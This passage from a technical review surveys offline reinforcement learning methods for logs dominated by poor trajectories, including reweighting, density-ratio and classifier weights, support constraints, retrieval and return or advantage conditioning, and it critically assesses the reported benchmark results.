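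Adding the same amount to every reward changes the relative weights, just as shifting a baseline does. A second version of the method, SWiFt, therefore subtracts the mean reward of all attempts at the same task and divides by their standard deviation. Attempts with below-average rewards then get negative weights, and the guarantee of a lower limit no longer holds.

Mukherjee and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on three attempts at each task, using six question-answering datasets and two prompt styles. SWiFt, which uses graded weights rather than a cut-off, had the highest accuracy in seven of the 12 experiments. On the science questions of the ARC dataset, it reached 79.9% when the model wrote out its reasoning, compared with 69.9% for filtering, which fine-tunes only on the best attempts. Without written reasoning, filtering was slightly more accurate, at 79.7% compared with 77.8%.

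Filtering agent logs is still common but can be wasteful. *AgentHER* (2026) estimates that keeping only successful runs discards 60–75% of the data. Le Roux and colleagues add that training without failures keeps the policy closer to the one that generated the log, which limits how much the policy can improve before it must generate new attempts.

Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBrew*, tested filtering on raw logs from GitHub, the note-taking application Notion and the database PostgreSQL. Qwen3-32B completed 9.5% of the test tasks before training, 10.3% after fine-tuning on all runs, and 12.3% after fine-tuning only on runs that a language-model judge had approved. On Notion, filtering lowered the success rate from 3.6% to zero. These percentages suggest a test set of fewer than 100 tasks, so the overall gain from filtering may be only about two tasks. Lyu and colleagues point out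 that a failed run may still contain actions useful for a different task, and filtering whole runs discards those actions too.

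## How can good steps be found inside mixed trajectories?

Whole-trajectory weighting gives every step in a trajectory the same weight, however good the step is. Suppose that the good policy in the running example earns 0.1 at each step, and that each bad trajectory matches it for 100 steps, then goes wrong and earns nothing more. The returns are still 100 and 10, but the bad trajectories now contain 99,000 good steps, while the good ones contain 10,000. Return weighting at T = 0.1 gives each of those 99,000 steps 1/22,026 of the weight of a step from a good trajectory.

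Some logs have no comparable trajectories. A chemical plant may run for months without a break. Its log could be cut into hour-long pieces, but the return of each piece would depend partly on the plant's state at the start. A fleet of cars may record only fragments, such as a lane change or a parking manoeuvre, and a fragment that begins next to the goal can earn a high return even under a mediocre policy. Advantage weighting adjusts for easy starts by using average returns, but with short fragments those averages leave out whatever the policy would have earned after the recording stopped.

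Researchers have tried to weight individual steps. One approach learns the weights from rewards, and another from a small set of examples known to be good.

### Weights as a ratio of two logs

In *Beyond Uniform Sampling* (2023), Hong and colleagues define the weight of a step as

w(s, a) = m_w(s, a) / m(s, a)

Here m(s, a) is the fraction of the log's steps in which action a occurs in state s, and m_w(s, a) is the same fraction in an imaginary, better log. A weight of 10 means the step is ten times as common in the better log as in the real one. The average reward per step in the better log equals the average of w(s, a) · r(s, a) over the real log, so a program can compare different weights without collecting new data.

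Maximising this average alone would put all the weight on the single most rewarding step. No policy could produce such a log, because a running robot cannot stay forever at the best instant of its stride. The weights therefore have to satisfy a flow condition, which requires visits to each state to match arrivals there:

m_w(s′) = Σ P(s′|s, a) · m_w(s, a)

The sum runs over all states and actions, and P(s′|s, a) is the chance that action a in state s leads to s′.

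Suppose 100 recorded cars reach a junction where left is the good choice, and 10 turn left while 90 turn right. Weighting each left turn by 10 and each right turn by 0 gives 100 arrivals and 100 departures, exactly what a policy of always turning left would produce. Weighting each left turn by 50 would give 500 departures from 100 arrivals, which is possible only if the steps leading to the junction also become five times as common.

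The condition also limits the effect of luck. A fragment that begins near the goal cannot gain weight unless the steps leading to its starting point gain weight too. The weight also depends only on the state and the action, so it is the same whether the outcome is lucky or unlucky. In the earlier example, a coin flip gives a reward of 1 or 0 and a safe action gives 0.6. Winning and losing flips have the same weight, so the coin is valued at 0.5 and the weights favour the safe action.

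Hong and colleagues leave out the discount factor because a discounted flow condition depends on where episodes start, which can't be determined from a log of fragments. Liu and Hofert (2024), in *Implicit and Explicit Policy Constraints for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, keep the discounted version and enforce it with a Lagrange multiplier, an extra variable that sets the penalty for violating the condition in each state. They learn several sets of weights at once to handle logs from several sources.

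### The training objective

Hong and colleagues train two neural networks, one for the weight of a state, w(s), and one for a factor that raises or lowers it for each action. The product is w(s, a). The networks maximise

average of [w(s, a) · r − λF · (w(s′) − w(s, a))²] − λK · average of [w(s, a) · ln w(s, a)]

where both averages are over the log.

The first term is the reward of the reweighted log. The second penalises violations of the flow condition by comparing the weight of each recorded step with the weight of the state it led to. This comparison is exact if only one action leads to that state, but too strict if several do. If half of the arrivals at a state have a weight of 2 and the other half 0, the flow condition gives the state a weight of 1, but the average squared difference is 1 instead of 0. The penalty can therefore push weights towards uniformity even when the flow is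 correct. It also covers only recorded arrivals, so it does not constrain the weight of a starting state unlike any that other trajectories reach.

The last term is the KL divergence between the reweighted log and the original, which discourages the networks from putting all the weight on a few rare steps. Its effect depends on the scale of the rewards. Suppose that in the running example the reward is 0.1 for good steps and 0.01 for bad ones. Keeping only the good steps, each with a weight of 100, raises the average reward per step by only 0.089 and gives a divergence of ln 100, or about 4.6. With λK = 0.2, the lower of the two values in the experiments, the penalty is 0.92. The best weights for good steps are then only 1.6 times those for bad steps. Anyone using the method on such a log would need to increase the rewards or reduce λK.

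The networks learn alongside the policy. Each training cycle draws a batch from the log, updates the weights once, then updates the Q-values and the policy once, using the current weights in their training objectives. In principle, only the penalty for leaving the log needs the weights, but weighting every term in CQL did somewhat better, scoring 64.9 against 57.1 on a Hopper log and 8.2 against 1.4 on a Walker2d log. Hong and colleagues suggest that when only the penalty is weighted, the policy can exploit unseen actions in states where the penalty has become weak.

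λK strongly affects the results. On four Hopper logs, CQL averaged 42 to 48 with λK = 0.2 and 8 to 12 with λK = 1. Raising λF from 0.1 to 5 made no consistent difference to CQL, so it is unclear how much of CQL's improvement comes from the flow condition. On one of these logs, however, the same change raised IQL's score from 16.8 to 75.1 (with λK = 1).

### Results on 72 logs

Hong and colleagues tested the method on 72 imbalanced logs made from D4RL data. Of these, 32 contain whole trajectories that begin in similar states, and another 32 contain fragments of 10 to 50 steps that begin in many different states. The remaining eight are small logs of 50,000 steps whose trajectories begin in similar states. They trained CQL, IQL and TD3+BC on each log for a million updates, with three random seeds.

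The strongest version of the method starts with advantage-weighted sampling and then learns density-ratio weights on top of it. The table gives average scores for two groups of 32 logs each, in which the share of good data is 1%, 5%, 10% or 50%. The CQL averages cover 31 logs in each group.

| Algorithm | Starting states | Uniform sampling | Advantage weighting | Advantage and density-ratio weighting |
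|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | Similar | 34 | 77 | 80 |
| IQL | Similar | 51 | 73 | 72 |
| TD3+BC | Similar | 32 | 63 | 64 |
| CQL | Diverse | 31 | 41 | 55 |
| IQL | Diverse | 40 | 53 | 58 |
| TD3+BC | Diverse | 28 | 41 | 47 |

When trajectories start from similar states, adding density-ratio weights to advantage weighting changes almost nothing. Density-ratio weights alone do worse, with IQL averaging about 64. On trajectory fragments, they raise the averages by 5 to 14 points, which supports the idea that they help when returns depend on where a trajectory begins. These gains are much smaller than Hong and colleagues' headline result of "up to five times better" than existing approaches.

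The benefit also varies between tasks. On HalfCheetah fragments with 5% expert data, the combined weights lowered CQL's score from 29.4 with uniform sampling to 7.0, but raised TD3+BC's from 4.4 to 45.8. When only 1% of the fragments came from an expert, CQL with the combined weights averaged 17 over the four robots, compared with 65 for whole trajectories. Diverse starts may not explain all of this difference. The description suggests that each trajectory supplied only one fragment, so a trajectory of 1,000 steps would have lost at least 95% of its data.

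Starting from advantage weighting can lower scores too. On one of D4RL's original AntMaze logs, IQL scored 72 with uniform sampling, about 64 with density-ratio weights alone, 22 with advantage weighting alone, and 30 with both. Advantage weighting suppresses the many trajectories that never reach the goal.

Hong and colleagues compared step-level weights with trajectory weights in a simpler setting, a grid of four rooms with a reward only at the goal. None of the 1,000 trajectories in the log followed the best route. Filtering and advantage weighting could only favour the least bad trajectories, whereas density-ratio weighting picked out good steps from different trajectories. The log reweighted this way closely matched the behaviour of the optimal policy.

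Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the method has no theoretical guarantee, because no general theory explains how current offline RL algorithms depend on imbalanced data. Learning such ratios also doesn't ensure good results. OptiDICE, an earlier method, solves a similar optimisation problem and then trains its policy by weighted cloning, but it did worse than CQL and IQL with uniform sampling.

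### Small logs and the number of good examples

The small logs help separate the effect of the number of good examples from the effect of their share. Each has 10% good data, like some of the full-size logs, but only a twentieth as many steps. With IQL and the combined weights, the score on the expert mixture fell from 125.4 on the full-size log to 24.0 on the small one for Ant, from 110.6 to 29.9 for Hopper, and from 87.1 to 3.2 for HalfCheetah.

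On the small logs, no method beat a random policy with 1% or 5% good data, so Hong and colleagues left those shares out of the comparison. A small log with 5% good data has 2,500 good steps, while a full-size log with 1% has 10,000. On the full-size logs with 1%, CQL with the combined weights reached the average of 65 mentioned above. A larger number of good steps was therefore far more useful than a larger share. However, the small logs also have fewer bad steps, so the number of good steps may not be the only cause.

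On these small logs, density-ratio weighting clearly beat advantage weighting when both were used with CQL, but the two performed about equally with IQL and TD3+BC. Hong and colleagues suggest that IQL is less prone to overfitting small logs because it only copies recorded actions.

### Weights from a trusted set

If a log has no rewards but a user has a few trajectories from a known expert, a classifier can learn to recognise steps that resemble the expert's. Li and colleagues use this idea in their 2023 paper on supplementary data, in a method called weighted behavioural cloning with the union dataset (WBCU).

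Let g(s, a) be the frequency of a step in the trusted set, and m(s, a) its frequency in the whole log, including the trusted set. The classifier's output c(s, a) lies between 0 and 1 and should be high for trusted steps. If both sets have the same total weight in training, the best output maximises

g(s, a) · ln c(s, a) + m(s, a) · ln(1 − c(s, a))

At the maximum, the slope is zero, so g/c = m/(1 − c). Rearranging gives

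w(s, a) = c(s, a) / (1 − c(s, a)) = g(s, a) / m(s, a)

This ratio converts the log's frequencies into the expert's. If the good and bad policies in the running example never share a step, good steps are 100 times as common in the trusted set as in the log. Their ideal output is then 100/101, or about 0.99, which gives them a weight of 100, while bad steps get a weight of 0. When good behaviour is rare, the weights are sensitive to small errors in the output. An output of 0.98 instead of 0.99 would roughly halve the weight.

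The classifier must also generalise. If it stores a separate output for every state and action, a good step that occurs only in the untrusted part of the log has g = 0 and gets a weight of 0. Li and colleagues prove that weighted cloning with such a table gives the same policy as cloning the trusted set alone.

A neural network can fail in a similar way by memorising the trusted steps. A smooth classifier gives similar outputs to similar steps, so it can recognise good behaviour that is not in the trusted set. Li and colleagues encourage smoothness with a gradient penalty, which keeps the slope of the classifier's output with respect to its input close to 1. They also prove that a linear classifier will separate all the good steps from the bad ones if the gap between them is wide enough, but acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether real data meets this condition.

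WBCU was compared with two methods from 2022, DemoDICE and DWBC. DemoDICE's weights are a compromise between matching the expert's distribution of steps and staying fairly close to the whole log's. DWBC trains the classifier and the policy together, and the classifier also receives the probability that the policy gives to each action. The classifier's output therefore no longer estimates the ratio g/m.

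Every method received one expert trajectory as its trusted set. The extra data were the replay and noisy-expert pools from the earlier cloning tests. The table gives scores averaged over the same four robots.

| Method | Noisy expert | Replay |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning the trusted trajectory | 38 | 38 |
| Cloning all the data | 35 | 92 |
| DemoDICE with gradient penalty | 49 | 94 |
| DWBC | 62 | 44 |
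| WBCU with gradient penalty | 64 | 94 |
| WBCU without gradient penalty | 30 | 6 |

WBCU is the only method near the top in both columns, but it depends heavily on the gradient penalty. DemoDICE also benefits from the penalty, and scored only 31 and 66 without it. The replay pool hardly tests the weights, because unweighted cloning already scored 92 on it. The noisy pool is harder, although two thirds of its trajectories are clean, and WBCU's return on Ant there was lower than unweighted cloning's (2,580 against 3,259). Neither pool resembles a log in which 99 out of 100 trajectories are bad.

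### Rewards or trusted examples?

Density-ratio weighting needs a reward at each step, while the classifier methods need trajectories that someone has already identified as good. Because a classifier only measures resemblance to those trajectories, it will tend to reject an unfamiliar action in a bad trajectory, even if that action is better than the expert's. A method that uses rewards could in principle favour that action, but the classifier still works if the rewards are missing or wrong.

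With returns like those in the running example, a user could treat the ten trajectories with the highest returns as the trusted set and use the classifier to search the other 990 for similar steps. This would suit the version of the example in which bad trajectories start well, but it would keep the weaknesses of selecting by return, such as favouring trajectories with easy starting positions.

### Cloning from corrupted logs

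A log can also be bad because of faulty sensors or deliberate tampering. Pandian and Baheri apply the classifier formula to such logs in *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning* (2025). They score whole trajectories instead of single steps, because some faults show up only over time. The classifier compares the log with a separate set of clean trajectories, and the policy learns from the log with weights kept between 0.001 and 2.

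The experiments used four D4RL logs in which 20% to 100% of the trajectories were corrupted by reversing positive rewards, adding noise to states or actions, or shuffling the recorded next states. With up to 60% of trajectories corrupted, the method kept more than 80% of its clean-data performance. With 60% corrupted, ordinary cloning kept only about half of its own.

Pandian and Baheri describe their error bound as independent of the fraction of corrupted trajectories, f, but this holds only if the upper limit on the weights is at least 1/(1 − f). A limit of 2 is high enough for 50% corruption but not for the 60% to 100% in many of the tests. In a log like the running example, where f = 0.99, the limit would have to be at least 100. One part of the bound multiplies the classifier's error by (1 + limit)², which would rise from 9 to about 10,200 if the limit went from 2 to 100.

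A low limit may still work if the classifier is very accurate. If it gave each of the ten good trajectories a weight of 2 and each of the 990 bad ones a weight of 0.001, the good trajectories would have 95% of the total weight. But if it gave each bad trajectory a weight of 0.1, the good ones would have only 17%.

The results at the highest corruption levels call for caution. On HalfCheetah, Pandian and Baheri report returns above 10,000 even after adding noise to the actions in every trajectory. Those returns are close to an expert's, although the log came from a partly trained policy, and cloning such a log normally yields less than half of an expert's return. Reweighting cannot explain this, since the log had no clean trajectories to favour. Random noise is also easier to overcome than consistent bad behaviour. When a policy learns an average action, errors in opposite directions tend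 to cancel, but the wrong actions of 990 similar bad trajectories would not.

### Choosing robot demonstrations by influence

Robot demonstrations often differ in quality even when all of them succeed, so they cannot be ranked by return. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates how much each demonstration helps the trained policy. It uses influence functions, which estimate, without retraining the model, how a result would change if one training example had slightly more weight.

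The method first trains a policy on all the demonstrations and runs it several times. It then estimates how each demonstrated step affected the probability of each action in those runs. The influence of a whole demonstration is

average over runs of [(R / H) · sum of its steps' effects on the run's actions]

where R is 1 for a successful run and −1 for a failure, and H is the maximum number of steps. A demonstration scores well if it made the actions in successful runs more likely, and badly if it did the same for failures. On the RoboMimic benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks, policies trained on less than a third of the demonstrations, selected in this way, could match the best existing results.

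This approach requires new trials with the robot, which a strictly offline learner cannot run, and a few trials give only noisy estimates. Influence functions also describe the effect of small changes in how the data are weighted, so they may be less reliable for predicting the effect of removing two thirds of the data.

*Quality over Quantity* (Lee, Min and colleagues, 2026) can score logged steps without new trials by using a small set of good demonstrations. For each step in the log, the method calculates the change to the policy's parameters that would make the recorded action more likely. It then compares the direction of that change with the corresponding direction for every step in the good demonstrations, and the highest similarity becomes the score. Using only the closest match avoids penalising a useful step, such as one that shows how to pick up an object, for being unlike unrelated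 parts of the task, such as turning a screw.

Selecting the highest-scoring steps worked poorly because the selection contained many similar moments of grasping and left out much of the reaching that comes before. Lee and colleagues therefore average the scores over each trajectory and keep the best trajectories whole. In one test, a simulated arm had to put a drink can in the correct bin, and the log held 100 successful and 100 failed attempts. Across their experiments, the method improved success rates by up to 23.2% in simulation and 30.0% on real robots, compared with methods that select data by the similarity of states and actions.

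In these tests, Lee and colleagues also gave the method useful information about the log by setting the number of trajectories to keep equal to the number of successes. When the number of successes is unknown, they keep half of the log. In the running example, this would leave 500 trajectories, at least 490 of them bad.

Selecting whole trajectories also discards useful steps. In the drink-can test, failed attempts contained the same reaching movements as successful ones, so discarding the failures removed those movements too. Density-ratio weighting could in principle keep them without overweighting grasps, because the flow condition lets a grasp gain weight only if the movements leading to it also gain weight.

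## Can the learner keep the bad data without being held to it?

Reweighting can remove useful information along with the bad behaviour. When Yue and colleagues gave every failed AntMaze trajectory a weight of zero, IQL's average score fell by about a third. Other methods keep the whole log and change the learner, by loosening the constraint that holds the policy to the data, adding information to the policy's input, or labelling each example with its quality. The learner can then still use the bad trajectories to learn where poor actions lead, and may find in them parts of a route that no good trajectory took.

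### Allowing any recorded action

In the running example, a KL penalty lets the policy favour a good action with a 1% share only if its advantage exceeds 4.6α. A support constraint allows any recorded action, so the policy can choose the good one whenever its Q-value is higher, whether its share is 1% or 50%. The bad data still help the learner estimate Q-values.

Continuous actions almost never repeat exactly, so the learner must estimate how common each action is and apply a cut-off to decide which ones count as recorded. A cut-off of 2% would forbid the good action in the running example. A cut-off of 0.5% would allow it, but would also allow mistakes that make up 1% of the actions in other states. The learner would then depend entirely on its Q-values to tell the good action from the mistakes, and Q-values are least reliable for rare actions.

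In *Beyond Uniform Sampling*, Hong and colleagues say that support constraints suit imbalanced data in theory, but that earlier research found no significant improvement over distributional constraints. Singh and colleagues blame the benchmarks, arguing that the policies behind the D4RL logs vary their actions about equally in every state and centre them on good actions, so a single constraint strength works well enough. To check this, they measured how far a policy trained with CQL departed from the log in each state. The standard deviation of this distance across states was about 2 on D4RL's AntMaze logs, compared with 9 and 18 on AntMaze logs they designed to be uneven.

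### Penalising common but poor actions

Singh and colleagues' own method, ReDS, turns CQL's penalty into an approximate support constraint. Ordinary CQL raises the Q-values of all recorded actions, including the bad ones. ReDS adds a second policy, ρ, which looks for actions that are common in the log but have poor Q-values. Each training cycle has three steps:

1. Train ρ to copy the log's actions with weights of exp(−A(s, a)/τ), where A is the advantage and τ is a temperature. The minus sign gives the worst actions the most weight, the reverse of IQL's rule.
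2. Update the Q-values with the usual Bellman error plus a penalty. Half of the penalty's downward push falls on actions from the current policy π and half on actions from ρ, while the upward push still covers all recorded actions.
3. Shift π towards actions with higher Q-values.

In a table, one update changes the Q-value of an action by

−α · ((π(a|s) + ρ(a|s)) / (2μ(a|s)) − 1)

Suppose the good action has a 1% share, π takes each action half the time, and ρ always takes the bad one. The good action's value then falls by 24α and the bad one's rises by 0.24α, about half the changes calculated earlier for ordinary CQL. Running CQL with half the α would therefore do almost as well in this state.

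ReDS helps more when good actions are more common. If the good and bad actions each had a 50% share, ordinary CQL would leave their Q-values unchanged, while ReDS would raise the good action's Q-value by 0.5α and lower the bad action's by the same amount.

Singh and colleagues tested ReDS on two kinds of AntMaze log. In the "noisy" logs, the actions are more random in some parts of the maze than in others. In the "biased" logs, the recorded policy is systematically skewed towards certain behaviours in certain areas.

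| Log | CQL | IQL | ReDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze, noisy | 55 | 44 | 73 |
| Medium maze, biased | 73 | 48 | 74 |
| Large maze, noisy | 42 | 39 | 53 |
| Large maze, biased | 50 | 41 | 45 |

ReDS clearly beat CQL on the noisy logs, which were more uneven, but not on the biased logs. Two earlier support methods, BEAR and EDAC, scored zero in the large mazes.

The robot-arm results are similar. On a pick-and-place task controlled from camera images, ReDS succeeded in 15.1% of attempts, CQL in 6.5%, and the policy that produced the log in 4%. On a sorting task, ReDS scored 23.1% and CQL 6.1% with a very uneven log, but they scored nearly the same (31.4% and 31.2%) with a more even log. ReDS also beat CQL overall on ten Atari games with logs from two or five policies.

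Part of these gains could come from a weaker constraint overall. If all the recorded actions in a state are equally good, ρ matches the behaviour policy and the new penalty is half of CQL's. In the AntMaze tests, every method used settings carried over from D4RL, so CQL was not tuned to the new logs. The earlier grid maze is better evidence for varying the constraint by state, because CQL failed there at every strength tested. None of these logs was designed to have a good share as low as 0.01.

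### Changing what the policy stays close to

TD3+BC keeps the policy close to the average recorded action, which may be an action that nobody took. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Constraint Conflict in Offline RL*, replace this average with a target that depends on the current policy. (They are a different group from the robotics researchers led by another Chen.) Their method, AWC, weights each recorded action by

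1 / ((π(s) − a)² + ε)

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. It drops actions with very low weights and trains a separate network to output the weighted geometric median of the rest. This is the point with the smallest weighted sum of distances to them, and outliers affect it less than they affect a mean.

In the earlier example, 99% of the recorded actions are −1 and 1% are +1. A policy that outputs −0.98 gets a target of −1, and one close to +1 gets a target of +1. The target no longer lies between the two actions, but a policy that starts near −1 is still held there. The weights depend only on distance, so rewards can help move the policy away from −1 only through the Q-value term in its objective.

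AWC had the best score on five of nine D4RL locomotion logs. It averaged 90.3, compared with 75.3 for TD3+BC. PRDC, an earlier method that also favours recorded actions close to the current policy, averaged 90.1, so AWC's particular weighting added little on these logs.

### Repeating the improvement step

The chains of policies that Choi and colleagues trained also move the reference point. With a squared-distance penalty, a chain can reach results that no single step can, unlike in the KL case described earlier. Choi and colleagues give the example of minimising ½(x² + 2y²) from (1, 1). Two steps of size 1 lead to (1/4, 1/9), while a single step that reaches x = 1/4 ends at y = 1/7.

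The main benefit for TD3+BC may come from value learning, which uses only the first policy in the chain. Choi and colleagues measured how far the policies' actions were from those recorded in the next state. In a chain of four, the first policy's actions were closer to the recorded ones than those of the corresponding policy in TD3+BC, while the last policy's were further away. This measurement does not show that the Q-values were more accurate.

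IQL allows a cleaner test of the chain itself, because its Q-values do not depend on the policy. The results were mixed. With IQL's usual weighted cloning as the first step, longer chains improved the score on Hopper's medium-replay log at one setting. On the expert logs for Hopper and HalfCheetah, longer chains collapsed at a setting where a single policy did well. With a different first step, longer chains raised the average score over nine logs at intermediate constraint strengths, but not at the weakest.

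A chain that starts near −0.98 can get stuck at −1 if the Q-values dip before +1, just as a single policy can. Repeating the step therefore doesn't remove the need to move the starting point away from the bad majority.

### Looking up similar states

Jiang and colleagues keep CQL's constraint and change what the networks receive as input. Their method, retrieval-based CQL (RB-CQL), looks up similar states in an auxiliary dataset taken from the same environment and related ones. For each state s, it works as follows:

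1. Score every auxiliary state by its similarity to s, using an inner product or a measure of distance.
2. Select the ten most similar states with a fast approximate search.
3. Average these ten states and append the average to s.
4. Give the combined input to the policy and Q-value networks, and train them with ordinary CQL.

The finished policy runs the same search at every step. The search retrieves only states, without the actions taken there or the rewards that followed, so it cannot directly supply good behaviour. It more plausibly helps the networks generalise. Two slightly different states near the exit of a maze may share many neighbours, which makes their inputs more alike. The networks can then apply what they learned in one state to the other, even if the log contains few examples of either. Poor trajectories help because they also contain valid positions and postures. In Hopper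 and Walker2d, the retrieved postures broadly resembled the robot's current one.

RB-CQL had the best final score in 10 of 12 tasks. Six of the 12 used AntMaze logs with increasing skew, and six used Hopper and Walker2d logs with 95%, 97% or 99% random data. On AntMaze, RB-CQL's score did not drop between the "Easy" and "Medium" levels of skew, and its lead over CQL grew as the logs became more skewed. On Hopper and Walker2d, Jiang and colleagues report wins at 95% and 97%, which suggests that the two exceptions were the logs with 99% random data. The 12 tasks exclude the "Hard+" AntMaze logs, on which every method failed.

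It is unclear how much of the gain comes from retrieval, because RB-CQL had access to the auxiliary dataset but CQL and TD3+BC did not. Jiang and colleagues did not test RB-CQL with retrieval from the training log alone, or with randomly chosen states instead of similar ones. Either test would have helped separate the benefit of retrieving similar states from the benefit of having more data. They acknowledge that the search needs a lot of computing power, and they tested the method only on states described by a short list of numbers, not on camera images.

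### Labelling trajectories with their return

A policy can also learn both good and bad behaviour if each example has a label. In return-conditioned learning, the policy receives the state and the trajectory's return g, and learns to predict the recorded action. After training, the user supplies a high return, and the policy produces the actions associated with it in the training data.

Decision Transformer, introduced in 2021, chooses actions to match a requested return, using a transformer, the type of network used in language models. Its input includes the earlier states, actions and rewards of the episode, and the requested return decreases as the policy collects reward. *RvS* (2021) describes a variant that uses the average reward over the remaining steps as the label. If an episode ends early, the missing steps count as zero reward, so an episode in which a robot falls gets a low label.

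Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, show how the label changes the behaviour policy. With unlimited data, Bayes' rule gives

π(a|s, g) = μ(a|s) · P(g|s, a) / P(g|s)

where P(g|s, a) is the chance of return g after action a in state s, and P(g|s) is the same chance averaged over the recorded actions. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same formula for tasks with several objectives. In the version of the running example where good and bad policies share all their states, the good action has a share of 0.01. It always goes with a return of 100, while the bad action never does. Asking for 100 therefore gives the good action a probability of 0.01 × 1/0.01 = 1. The 990 bad trajectories stay in the log, but they affect only the answers to requests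 for a return of 10.

A network may not learn this distinction easily. If it ignores the label and always gives the good action a probability of 1%, its average loss per step is only 0.056 nats higher than that of a perfect predictor. With an even mixture of good and bad behaviour, ignoring the label would add 0.69 nats. The training signal for using the label is therefore much weaker when good behaviour is rare.

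### What happens when the requested return is rare

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that the guarantee for this method weakens as the requested return becomes rarer. Let c be the smallest chance, over all starting states, that a recorded trajectory achieves the requested return. Let ε be the largest chance that a step has something other than its usual outcome. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and episodes last H steps, the gap between the requested and actual return is at most

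ε · (1/c + 2) · H²

even with unlimited data. If the environment is fully predictable, ε is zero and there is no gap. With c = 0.01 and H = 1,000, however, ε must be below about one in a million for the bound to fall under 90.

A small example shows how chance and rarity combine. Suppose that a good action makes up 1% of the log and earns a reward of 1 in 99% of cases, while a bad action makes up the other 99% and earns 1 in only 1% of cases. Half of all the recorded successes then come from the bad action:

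0.01 × 0.99 = 0.99 × 0.01

A policy conditioned on a return of 1 chooses each action half the time and earns 0.5 on average, although always taking the good action would earn 0.99. Conditioning on 0, the only other return in this log, does worse. A learner that estimates Q-values would find an average of 0.99 for the good action and 0.01 for the bad one, and could choose correctly.

With limited data, the policy also learns the actions for each return imperfectly, which adds further error. Brandfonbrener and colleagues' bound on this error is proportional to 1/c, where c must now cover every state along the way. The bound shrinks only with the fourth root of the log's size. If the requested return becomes ten times rarer and nothing else changes, keeping the bound the same would take 10,000 times as much data. The bound is an upper limit, so a real network may do much better.

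High returns can be extremely rare even when each good step is common. In another of their examples, the better of two routes offers a reward of 1 at each step, but the recorded policy collects it only 10% of the time. The other route offers 0.5 per step, which the policy collects half the time. Moderate returns are more likely to come from the worse route. To make the policy prefer the better one, the user must ask for a return above H/2, where H is the number of steps in an episode. At most one trajectory in 10^(H/2) achieves that, or one in ten billion for an episode of 20 steps. A method that learns Q-values needs only enough examples of the individual steps.

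For the same reason, return-conditioned policies cannot generally stitch trajectories together. Suppose one group of trajectories passes through a junction and then fails, while a second group starts elsewhere, passes through the same junction and succeeds. Every step in the first group has a low return, including the steps that led correctly to the junction.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues found these problems in practice. In one task, a point had to reach a central goal surrounded by a ring of negative rewards. The log came from a random walk that hardly ever achieved a positive return, and return-conditioned policies trained on it never learned to achieve one. When the reward instead rose smoothly towards the goal, these policies did well, though not as well as IQL. IQL and TD3+BC also outperformed them on most of the D4RL logs tested, especially in AntMaze. Decision Transformer did best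 on a log of 25 human demonstrations of pen-turning, which were good but covered few states.

The closest alternative is to clone only the trajectories with the highest returns, which did about as well as Decision Transformer in the benchmark comparison that Singh and colleagues compiled. On six D4RL locomotion logs, cloning the top 10% averaged 82.0, Decision Transformer averaged 81.4, and cloning everything averaged 49.3. In principle, labels should work better than cloning only the best trajectories, because the network can learn from all the data how the environment responds. These logs contain many high-return trajectories, so the comparison does not show which method would do better if there were only ten.

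### Labelling each step with its advantage

Labelling each step separately avoids giving every action in a failed trajectory the same low mark. At the company Physical Intelligence, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, used such labels to train a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Its data included human demonstrations, the robot's own successes and failures, and corrections by people who took over during an attempt.

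A separate network learns to predict how many steps remain until the task succeeds, with a large penalty for failure. An action's advantage measures how much closer the following steps brought success than expected. If the network predicts 100 remaining steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 30 instead of the expected 50, the robot has saved 20 steps and the action's advantage is +20. Actions whose advantage exceeds a threshold get the text label "Advantage: positive", and the rest get "Advantage: negative". Human corrections always get the positive label. The model trains on all the data with these labels in its input, and the user asks for positive actions when running the robot.

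This also lets the value network learn from failures to recognise when an attempt is going wrong, and lets the main model learn from them what negative actions look like. Amin and colleagues contrast this with advantage-weighted regression, which gives low-advantage steps so little weight that it acts as a kind of filter.

The threshold matters a great deal in a skewed log. Amin and colleagues set it for each task at a percentile of the value network's predictions, which is reasonable when most of the data are competent demonstrations. In the running example, the top 30% of steps would contain at most 10,000 good steps and at least 290,000 bad ones, and all of them would be labelled positive.

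Even a fairly accurate label can be too weak when good actions are rare. Suppose that 90% of good actions and 10% of bad ones receive a positive label. With a good share of 0.01, only about 8% of the actions labelled positive are good. A technique called classifier-free guidance can strengthen the label's effect. During training, the label is sometimes missing, so the model learns to act both with and without it. The user can then choose actions according to

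μ(a|s) · (π(a|s, positive) / μ(a|s))^β

where a larger β gives the label more influence. In this example, the good action's probability rises from 8% at β = 1 to 45% at β = 2 and 88% at β = 3. Amin and colleagues warn that high values can push the robot towards extreme, aggressive movements, and they mainly adjust the threshold instead.

*ALIGN* (2026) addresses two weaknesses of such labels. Thresholding an estimated advantage can produce noisy labels, and a label in the text prompt may have little effect on the robot's movements. ALIGN trains a model to predict the label category directly from comparisons between pairs, and feeds the label into the part of the network that generates the movements. Its tests use robot logs of stacking bowls and hanging keys, which deliberately mix ordinary demonstrations with trajectories full of retries.

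Amin and colleagues report that their full method more than doubled the number of successful tasks per hour and more than halved the failure rate for making espresso and folding varied laundry. The robot made espresso for 13 hours without stopping. We cannot credit these gains to the advantage labels alone, because the method also collected new attempts and human corrections. An earlier stage of training gives more direct evidence. After the team fine-tuned two models on demonstrations of the target task, the one that had learned with advantage labels performed better than the one that had learned without them.
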